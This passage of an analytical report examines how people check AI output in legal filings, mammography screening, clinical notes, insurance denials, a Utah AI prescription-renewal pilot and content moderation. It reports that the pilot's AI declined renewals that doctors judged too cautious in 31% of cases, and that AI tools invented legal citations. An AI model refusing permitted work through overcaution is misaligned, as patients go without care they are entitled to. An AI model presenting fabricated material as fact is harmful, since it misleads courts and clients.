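Courts have added their own rules. New York's Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, permits AI and offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge adopts it, anyone who files a document, including people without lawyers, must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material, and their signature certifies that they did. According to Restrepo and colleagues, the Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative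 AI. Such disclosure helps a judge decide which briefs to check more closely, but it doesn't improve the lawyer's own check. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule but declined to adopt it.

In July 2026 Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, argued that lawyers lack the evidence to use the freedom Opinion 512 gives them. To check less, a lawyer would need to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are, and how likely she is to notice them. Existing studies cover a few tools at one point in time, and most measure only how often the tools fail. In one study that Williams cites, commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, but a lawyer can't infer from that how this year's version of a tool will handle her case. Without better evidence, she must check everything or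 accept a risk she can't measure.

A firm's own trial run rarely establishes how reliable a tool is. If a lawyer tests it on 20 documents and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at a 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, she would need about 300 documents in a row without an error, and she might have to start again when the vendor updates the model. A written policy doesn't guarantee that lawyers will check the output either. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's policy required independent verification of AI output.

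Statistical methods can be applied to generated documents even though each one is unique, so Williams goes too far in ruling them out. Liu and colleagues counted false citations across hundreds of different documents and got a usable rate. A large firm that produces thousands of similar contract summaries could feasibly test 300 of them. Williams's argument is strongest for omissions in legal research, where checking each test item means doing the research again.

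### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj argues that AI's efficiency gains "will be met by a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" its output, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. He calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). In a reply on Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practising lawyer objects that the paper has no new empirical evidence. The reply adds that lawyers adopt AI for particular parts of a file, so failure at research doesn't make it useless elsewhere.

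Whether the paradox holds depends on how much of the original work the reviewer repeats. Suppose a lawyer takes six hours to find and read the cases for a research memo and two hours to write it. An AI drafts the memo in minutes, but she still spends six hours finding and reading cases to learn whether it is right and complete. She then spends half an hour weeding out fake cases and another half hour on corrections, for a total of seven hours instead of eight. She could easily lose the hour saved to fixing a bad draft.

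Now suppose she has already read the cases and needs four hours to turn her notes into an argument. If she instead checks an AI draft against her notes in an hour and corrects it in another half hour, she saves two and a half hours. She already knows what the cases decided and would notice if an important one were missing. These figures are invented, but the contrast comes from the tasks themselves, because the first check repeats most of the work while this one relies on reading she has already done.

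*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which language models helped law students draft documents faster, but this doesn't establish that the students would have saved time on a filing they had to verify in full. The paper also cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) recommends light checking for low-stakes tasks and heavy checking for core legal work. Stakes matter, but a high-stakes letter is still quick to check if it restates facts the lawyer knows by heart.

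The word "correspondingly" in Yuvaraj's claim is also too strong, because checking time depends on how many claims and sources a draft contains, which don't increase just because a model writes faster. However, Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and that these cases are less famous, which makes them harder to verify. A lawyer can limit this by telling the AI to use only cases she supplies. Human drafts need checking too. A partner already reviews a junior's brief, so only the additional checking should count against the AI.

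### Failures that reached the courts

Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It is the main source of numbers on failed checks. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to an analysis by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Williams gives an undated count of more than 2,293.

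Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States. Lawyers were involved in 587 of these (39%) and people representing themselves in 885. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

The worldwide total of cases has grown fast but fairly steadily this year. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at about 712 in late December, and Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May, an increase of roughly five cases a day. The pace from May to October was about the same.

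These counts include only detected failures. They can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many lawyers filed AI-assisted briefs in the same period or how many false citations went unnoticed. A rise in cases could mean that lawyers check less, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents have become better at spotting fakes. The database probably underrepresents misread cases and omissions, since judges can recognise an invented case much more easily than either.

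Most penalties are small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 (27%) of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. In the earlier example, looking up every case was worthwhile if half of the fakes were discovered and the penalty was at least about $2,700. The median fine is slightly higher, but most of the cases have no recorded fine. Fines alone are therefore a weak reason to do even the cheapest check, and they come nowhere near justifying six hours of reading.

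Penalties for missed AI errors can go beyond fines. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising there for six months. Fortune (2026) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal and barred the lawyer from filing there again without another lawyer's approval. In the largest case involving US lawyers, a judge in Oregon imposed about $110,000 on two lawyers over 23 invented citations and eight invented quotations. Judges also consider how lawyers behave once someone finds the error. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less had she been more forthcoming. Because such penalties partly punish evasion, their size is a poor guide to the penalty for a missed check alone.

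When a filer doesn't check citations, much of the work falls to opponents and judges, who have to search for cases that don't exist. Courts sometimes make the filer pay for that work. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that lawyers at Arnold & Porter won more than $66,000 in a case against a person representing themselves. Such awards come closer than a $3,000 fine to making filers pay for the damage they cause, though the winner still has to collect the money.

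Well-resourced firms also fail to catch AI errors. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prominent firms in the United States, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge over AI hallucinations. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes the incident as the most high-profile in a wave of such cases. A firm of that size can afford all the databases and reviewers it needs, so the price of checking probably doesn't explain the failure. One apology can't show whether large firms fail more or less often than small ones.

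Lawyers also need to check the output of specialist legal tools, so banning ChatGPT isn't enough. Vaquill could identify the AI tool in only 117 of the lawyers' cases, and roughly 30 to 40 of those involved a product sold to lawyers. In one, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, from the publisher of the Westlaw legal database.

### Sampling in document review

Lawyers have long accepted partial checking when they sort documents for a lawsuit. Each side must usually hand over the documents relevant to the dispute, and may have to sort through millions of emails to find them. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, software learns from the labels and sorts the rest, and the lawyers check samples of the result. Williams notes that American courts have accepted this for more than a decade.

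Suppose a company has a million documents. The software marks 100,000 as relevant, and lawyers read all of these and confirm 80,000. They also need to know how many relevant documents are among the 900,000 that the software set aside. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *e* at 95% confidence, they need a random sample of about:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

They don't yet know *p*, so they use 50%, the value that requires the largest sample. For a margin of error of two percentage points, *n* is about 2,400. It would be almost the same for nine million documents, so sampling is cheap for large collections.

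Suppose 24 of the 2,400 sampled documents, or 1%, are relevant. The margin of error at that share is only about 0.4 percentage points, so the software missed an estimated 9,000 relevant documents, with a plausible range of 5,400 to 12,600. It found about 90% of the relevant documents (80,000 out of 89,000), with a plausible range of 86% to 94%. At a minute per document and $120 an hour, reading the sample costs $4,800, while reading all 900,000 documents would cost $1.8 million.

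The best-known evidence on cost is a 2011 study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack. In the projects they examined, people using review software had to read an average of 1.9% of the documents, and their results were at least as accurate as those of a full manual review. The figure leaves out the cost of software and specialists, so the saving in money would be smaller than the saving in reading.

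The estimate depends on how accurately people label the sample. If they mark 1% of the irrelevant documents as relevant, they add about 24 documents to the count and double the estimate of what the software missed. In a 90% result, all documents also count equally. The missing tenth could include an email that decides the case, so lawyers often add targeted searches for key people and dates.

Generative AI can do this sorting as well. If it only marks documents as relevant or irrelevant, lawyers can test it with the same sample, because they can still count its mistakes in a fixed collection. If it also summarises what the documents prove, lawyers can't use the sample to check whether the summary is right. Lawyers are adopting generative AI faster than they are testing it in this way. In surveys that Williams cites, the share of legal professionals using generative AI for any work rose from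 14% to 26% in 2025, and organisation-wide use reached about 40% in 2026. In another 2026 survey, 83% of in-house legal leaders couldn't measure whether their spending on AI was working.

Sampling suits document review because the parties can tolerate a known share of misses. A lawyer can't check only a sample of the citations in a brief, because a court won't excuse one invented case even if the rest are real. She can still sample earlier work to learn which kinds of error her tools make, then focus her reading on those.

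## Reviewing AI work in medicine

Breast screening relied on expensive checking long before AI. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few show cancer, and AI now lets screening programmes choose which mammograms get a second reader. Notes drafted by AI are harder to check, because the doctor has to compare them with a conversation that is already over. Doctors at health insurers have sometimes spent about a second checking a computer's refusal.

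### One reader or two for a mammogram

In *double reading*, two radiologists each look at a woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Uncertain cases can go to a consensus meeting. A second reader helps because small tumours are easy to miss. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Healthcare in Europe's *AI-supported mammography found to be safe and workload-saving* cites estimates that radiologists should have spotted 20–30% of *interval cancers* (those found between screenings) at the previous screening.

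The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which women's mammograms need two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists switched on the marks only at the end of each reading.

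Radiologists could see the risk scores from the start. The researchers wanted the scores to lead them to look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

The last two rows of this table come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (January 2026).

| | Double reading | AI-supported |
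|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |

In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, the AI group had 76 more cancers detected and only seven more false alarms, with 44% fewer readings. The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) reports that AI reduced interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, but chance could easily explain the difference. The trial was designed only to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and its result is consistent with anything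 from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

Nobody timed the radiologists, so the hours saved have to be estimated. The researchers assumed that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, so the 48,444 readings saved would have taken about 970 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, cites an experiment in which radiologists took nearly two and a half minutes per case. At that speed, the saving is about 2,000 hours. At the illustrative rate of $120 an hour, the time saved is worth between $116,000 and $240,000, or about $2.20 to $4.50 per woman. Software that costs less than that would pay for itself in reading time alone.

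Radiologists still read every case, and they often overruled the software. It flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 recalled.

The programme saved so much work because the software was good at sorting images by risk. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so the second readings went to the small group where a cancer was most likely. The results don't show how much of the extra detection came from the scores and how much from the marks on the images. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of screening experience, and novices might do worse with the same software. Sánchez (2026) also notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis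 (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

Other programmes use AI differently. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI cut the reading workload in Denmark's programme by 33.5%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes using AI alongside two radiologists, which can find more cancers but saves no readings. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Radiologists still discussed the images that the AI flagged before recalling anyone, but the result suggests that a programme might eventually need people to read only those images. MASAI's lead researcher, Kristina Lång, said in 2023 that her system needed at least one radiologist in charge of detection.

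### Checking AI-drafted notes and messages

An *AI scribe* records a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to correct and sign. The doctor has to check that the symptoms, drugs and doses are right, that the note matches the prescriptions and tests she ordered, and that nothing important is missing. She also has to look for changes of meaning, such as a draft saying that a patient agreed to stop a tablet when she said only that they might stop it next month.

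*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) argues that omissions are harder to detect than obvious inventions. If an AI scribe invents a knee operation, the doctor may remember that her patient never had one. But when the scribe leaves out chest pain that he mentioned in passing, the note still looks complete. Reviewers in the Mount Sinai chart-review study had the same difficulty when the model missed a value.

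The doctor has to remember the conversation to notice the omission. She usually can't check the note during the consultation, because the draft isn't ready and the scribe is meant to let her concentrate on the patient. If she checks at the end of the day, she may have seen several similar patients since. Colleagues who use the note later are less likely to notice the omission, because they never heard the conversation. Going through a recording or transcript would help, but it takes time.

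A hospital that measures only the time saved by AI drafts may reward doctors for careless checking. Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctor sees 20 patients a day and takes five minutes to write each note herself. Skimming each AI draft in one minute would save her 80 minutes a day, while checking it properly in three minutes would save her 40.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, August 2026) is the best summary of the effects on doctors. This meta-analysis covers 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals, but it combines results only for AI scribes because the other tools were too different from one another. With scribes, professionals felt less rushed and reported less effort and exhaustion, and their odds of burnout were about half as high.

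Gong and colleagues also rated how certain the evidence is:

| Finding | Certainty |
|---|---|
| AI scribes reduce cognitive workload | Moderate |
| AI scribes reduce burnout | Low |
| Effects of imaging AI and decision-support tools on workload (mixed, with some increases) | Very low |

"Moderate" seems generous for the workload finding, since each combined result came from just two studies. Most users were volunteers who adopted the tools early, and few studies followed them for more than three months. The burnout result is also unlikely to hold everywhere. Gong and colleagues estimate that in a new setting, the odds of burnout could be anywhere from 94% lower to almost four times as high. They found no significant reduction in documentation time, though that result came from only two studies. No study used a validated measure of the burden of checking, so doctors may feel better partly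 because they check less.

In a randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time spent on each note by about 9.5% compared with doctors who had no scribe, and the other made no significant difference.

AI also drafts replies to patients' messages. Checking them is easier in one respect, because the doctor has the patient's question in front of her. She still has to compare the draft with the medical record and decide whether the patient needs urgent care. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) found no saving in reply time at a Californian health system. Doctors with AI drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages, and their replies were about 18% longer.

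Doctors also send AI drafts that contain mistakes. In a simulation reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and planted errors in four of the replies. Between 65% and 75% of the doctors missed each error, and the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Catching roughly 30% of errors is poor for qualified doctors, though they might take more care with real patients.

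Hospitals can't easily detect this problem from their own records. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina et al., 2026) cites a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records. When people and the AI disagreed, the people were wrong in nearly half of the cases. To measure the catch rate, a hospital therefore needs someone else to settle the disagreements.

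In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents, 13 of them specifically about AI scribes. The guidance on scribes treats the doctor's review as the main safeguard, but the documents don't specify how thorough the review should be or how much time the doctor should have for it. The EU AI Act doesn't fill this gap for most scribes. Drafting clinical text doesn't by itself make a tool high-risk under the Act, according to *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026). The Act's oversight duties will cover a scribe if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval.

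### Insurance refusals signed in seconds

Health insurers employ doctors to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In 2023 ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, a large US insurer, used software to check whether each claim was for a test or procedure that the company would pay for given the patient's diagnosis. The software sent the claims that didn't match to doctors, who could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

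At that speed, all 300,000 decisions took about 100 hours of doctors' time, or $12,000 at the illustrative rate of $120 an hour. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours and cost $3 million.

Cigna replied that the software only matches codes, doesn't use AI, and speeds up payments to doctors. It also said that no patient was denied care, since the treatment had already taken place. Patients could still be billed for it. Some mismatches may have been so clear that a doctor had nothing to add. But a doctor can't open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the review was nominal in any case that depended on the file.

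A lawsuit filed in 2023 accuses UnitedHealth, another large insurer, of relying on an algorithm to cut off payment for elderly patients' nursing-home care. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay. The news site STAT reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of its predictions. If so, the staff had little authority to disagree, however much time they had. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care planning and doesn't make coverage decisions.

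The lawsuit also alleges that patients win about 90% of their appeals against these refusals. This doesn't mean that 90% of the refusals were wrong, because very few patients appeal and those with strong cases are probably more likely to.

New rules require a person to make these decisions. Since 2024, insurers that run private Medicare plans for older Americans have had to consider each patient's circumstances, so they can't rely on an algorithm alone. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal personally and use independent judgement.

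These laws make it harder to defend signing refusals in batches, but SB 1120 sets no minimum review time. A regulator could ask insurers for the average time per refusal and the share of the software's recommendations that doctors reject. Very short times would be strong evidence that the review is nominal, but longer times would be weaker evidence of real review, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it.

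### AI that works without a doctor reading each result

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that reads retinal photographs without a specialist. Sánchez describes the trial behind it, a study of 900 people with diabetes. The system detected 87.2% of the patients with disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

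Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The AI refers 87 of them to an eye specialist, along with about 84 healthy people. The specialist examines about 171 patients instead of 1,000 and can correct the false alarms, but she never sees the 13 patients whose disease the AI missed. This may still be better than having a specialist read every photograph, if many patients would otherwise go without screening. Screening with the AI works partly because the AI answers one narrow question and patients come back for another check.

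In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment plans or handling controlled or addictive drugs. A doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of drug. After that, Fortune reports, the AI can renew prescriptions by itself, and doctors review a random 10% of the renewals.

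If the doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The later sample is an audit, so it prevents few individual errors.

Doctronic said at the launch that its AI matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, doctors immediately agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In total, 97% of the recommendations were approved by at least one doctor. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first didn't immediately approve, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

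The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of these decisions too cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. If it does, the reviews of the old version will be weaker evidence about the new one. In April Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately, complaining that it had learned of it only after launch. The state replied that it had vetted the company's safety plan, and it later set up a working group with the board. About seven months into the pilot, doctors were still reviewing the AI's decisions.

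Utah has since added pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). In October the state also allowed an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne. A doctor must still review every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

Some proposals would remove that requirement more widely. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, has drafted a state law that would let companies get a licence to diagnose and treat patients with AI alone. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that if a state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional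 licence based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the draft law failed in Idaho and Iowa.

The American Medical Association opposes such licences, and its answer in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* is "Not AI". Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, objects that an AI agent is a product sold for profit. He adds that it can affect more people in a day than any clinician can (Nonalgorithmic, *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?*, 2026). This reach is a good reason to require more evidence before approval, because a fault could harm thousands of patients before a review of sampled cases revealed it. It is a weaker reason to have a doctor sign every renewal, especially if she signs without reading.

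### Who pays for the review and who is liable

US doctors generally can't charge separately for checking an AI-drafted note. The visit fee has to cover it, so a careful check uses time that the doctor could spend with another patient. In the online discussions that Atiku and colleagues analysed, some health workers expected managers to add work before anyone had accounted for the time spent checking. That evidence is anecdotal, but a clinic paid by the visit has an obvious reason to add work. In Sweden, the public health system pays both for mammogram readings and for treating the cancers that radiologists miss, so it has a financial reason to keep the readings that find cancers.

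Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that patients in Utah pay $4 for a renewal. At the illustrative rate of $120 an hour, that buys two minutes of a doctor's time. If a review takes two minutes, checking every renewal uses up the whole fee, while checking one in ten costs an average of 40 cents per renewal. Doctronic therefore has a strong financial reason to stop reviewing every renewal.

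Doctors remain responsible for the AI-drafted notes they sign. Preston and colleagues point out that this makes them accountable for text they didn't fully write and for omissions they may be unable to see. They cite research suggesting that neither training nor accountability effectively remedies automation bias. Liability may therefore determine who pays for an error without making the error less likely. A hospital that wants better checks would do more good by setting aside time for them than by relying on liability.

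When AI acts alone, more of the liability can move to the company. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers its AI, and IT Brief UK quotes its co-founder: "we will take the risk". Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company follows its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). That agreement concerns professional discipline, so it shouldn't by itself prevent an injured patient from suing.

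Insurers usually have less to lose from a wrong decision. For most Americans insured through an employer, federal law generally limits a successful claim to the refused benefit and sometimes legal costs. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $2,000 scan may therefore have to pay little more than the $2,000 it already owed, and it keeps the money if the patient never appeals.

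## Reviewing AI decisions in content moderation

Social media platforms make far more decisions than hospitals or insurers, and software makes most of them alone. Social Media Today reports that in the second half of 2025, TikTok's automated systems handled 93.8% of the rule-breaking content it acted on in the EU without human review. Moderators mostly see posts that the software classifies with low confidence, posts that users report, and decisions that authors appeal.

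### From the filter to the appeal

Suppose someone posts a comment in Estonian that uses a slang name for an ethnic minority. A *classifier*, software trained on earlier decisions, scores how likely the comment is to break the platform's rules. The platform removes the comment immediately if the score is above an upper threshold, leaves it up if the score is below a lower threshold, and queues it for human review if the score falls in between.

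A front-line moderator then reads the comment and decides whether it breaks the rules. If she can't tell whether the slang is an insult or a joke, she passes the comment to a specialist, who might know Estonian politics or the platform's policy on slurs.

Software can also sort doubtful posts by the reason for the doubt. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model can flag that the evidence is unclear or that the rules don't cover the case. Senior reviewers get the posts with unclear evidence. Gaps in the rules lead to an update of the guidelines or the model, which can settle many later cases.

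Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law for online platforms, the man can complain to the platform if it removes his comment. If he loses, he can go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Someone who reported the comment can also appeal if the platform leaves it up.

### How thresholds set the errors and the staffing

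The thresholds determine how many harmless posts the platform removes, how many harmful ones it misses and how many moderators it needs. In this invented example, a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 100,000 break its rules.

| Classifier's score | Posts | Posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 50,000 | 48,000 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 40,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 110,000 | 16,500 |
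| Below 0.50 | 9,800,000 | 11,500 |

A moderator takes 36 seconds per post, earns $20 an hour and decides correctly 90% of the time. The platform could choose any of these policies:

| Policy | Wrongful removals | Harmful posts missed | Moderators per day (8-hour shifts) | Daily wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove above 0.95, review nothing | 2,000 | 52,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Remove above 0.80, review nothing | 18,000 | 28,000 | 0 | $0 |
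| Remove above 0.95, review 0.80 to 0.95 | 3,600 | 30,400 | 50 | $8,000 |
| Remove above 0.95, review 0.50 to 0.95 | 12,950 | 15,550 | 188 | $30,000 |

Without moderators, lowering the removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 removes 24,000 more harmful posts and 16,000 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if missing a harmful post is at least two-thirds as bad as removing a harmless one. If moderators review these 40,000 additional posts instead, wrongful removals fall from 18,000 to 3,600, at a cost of $8,000 a day.

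Extending the queue down to 0.50 is worse value. The first 40,000 reviews cost about 37 cents per harmful post removed, while the next 110,000 cost $1.48 per harmful post removed. These extra reviews also add 9,350 wrongful removals, because most of the posts are harmless and the moderators get one in ten wrong. If each post took twice as long to review, the platform would need twice as many moderators.

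Meta adjusted its filters in early 2025 to remove fewer posts by mistake. TechRound reports that violent and graphic material then rose to roughly 0.09% of viewed content on Facebook, and that Meta attributed part of the rise to the change.

The best classifier also depends on these trade-offs. In the benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026), one model did best when at most 5% of posts were harmful, but models with lower miss rates did better when a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm. Human review reduced errors fastest for models whose confidence reliably predicted their mistakes, because posts that a model misclassifies with high confidence are not sent to reviewers.

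Hate speech is harder to sort than the posts in the invented example. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and had three people label each one. An average of 0.29% were hateful across eight languages. No threshold let a classifier find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, had the same problem.

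The classifiers were much better at ranking. On average, moderators could find about half of the hateful tweets by reading the 3.2% with the highest scores. Based on those averages, about one in 22 of the tweets they read would be hateful. Tonneau and colleagues assume that three people review each tweet, and that each reviewer reads 100 tweets an hour and costs $20 an hour. Review would then cost 60 cents a tweet, or about $13 for each hateful tweet found.

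They also simulated a queue that put widely seen tweets first. With the staffing that Twitter (now X) reported in 2023, moderators would have prevented about a quarter of exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of the exposure would have cost about $66 million for English, or 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, and about $21 million for German.

Tonneau and colleagues call this financially feasible because the maximum fines are much higher, at €50 million under the German law then in force. But a company compares the cost of moderators with the fine it expects to pay. If it saw a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine each year, it would expect to pay €5 million a year, which is less than the moderators would cost. The cost estimate is probably too high, though, because platforms are unlikely to have three people review every post.

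### What the platforms' EU reports show

According to the European Commission, the DSA requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation systems. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. At that rate, a million automated removals would include 24,000 mistakes.

The software could be making more mistakes than TikTok's error rate shows. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) defined that rate as the share of videos and ads that TikTok reinstated after an appeal. This leaves out wrongful removals that nobody appealed and harmful posts that the software missed.

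In *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, Pingen (2026) reports that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, nearly 50 million. As with appeals against insurance refusals, this percentage isn't the error rate for all decisions.

Platforms also leave up posts they should remove. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which a platform had refused to take down reported hate speech, and overturned 70% of those decisions, according to Courthouse News. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. Because these are disputed cases, the rates may partly reflect which users appeal on each platform.

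Speed matters because most of a post's viewers may see it soon after it appears. Social Media Today reports that TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours in the second half of 2025. Quick appeals also reduce the harm from wrongful removals. The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025) reports that TikTok reinstated almost 1.5 million items after appeals in late 2024, and that it decides appeals in less than two hours.

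Some languages have very few moderators. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had six moderators for Estonian that year, eight for Croatian who also handled Serbian, and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Keeping one moderator on duty around the clock takes at least four or five full-time people, so six Estonian speakers are enough for about one at a time. If that moderator is ill or the queue suddenly grows, a comment in Estonian may have to wait or go to someone who relies on machine translation.

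Automated decisions also tend to reflect local differences less. *Trading nuance for scale*, an analysis of 439 million decisions by eight large platforms, found that the platforms made the vast majority automatically and applied them uniformly across the EU. Uniform decisions work well for scams, which are unwelcome everywhere, but are riskier for political speech, because the same word can be an insult in one country and harmless in another.

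### Whether a person must decide every appeal

Article 20(6) of the DSA, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from leaving those decisions entirely to software. This could mean a person must look at every complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues for a looser reading, in which staff supervise the system without examining each case, and warns that the stricter reading could require enormous amounts of labour.

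The wording allows the looser reading, but a rough calculation suggests that platforms could afford the stricter one. Reviewing all 165 million contested decisions at 36 seconds each would take 1.65 million hours and cost $33 million at $20 an hour. At five minutes each, it would cost $275 million. Both totals cover all the platforms over about two years, and the platforms already pay people to review some of these complaints. Neither total accounts for management, training or the difficulty of finding staff for languages with few speakers. Even so, cost is a weak reason for the largest platforms to let software decide appeals alone.

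A more serious problem is that the Act doesn't define "appropriately qualified". Article 42 requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, and the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support, according to Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. This lets outsiders see some of what is missing, but it doesn't set a standard, so a platform could comply by reporting that it has no moderators for Maltese.

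### Comparing moderators with language models

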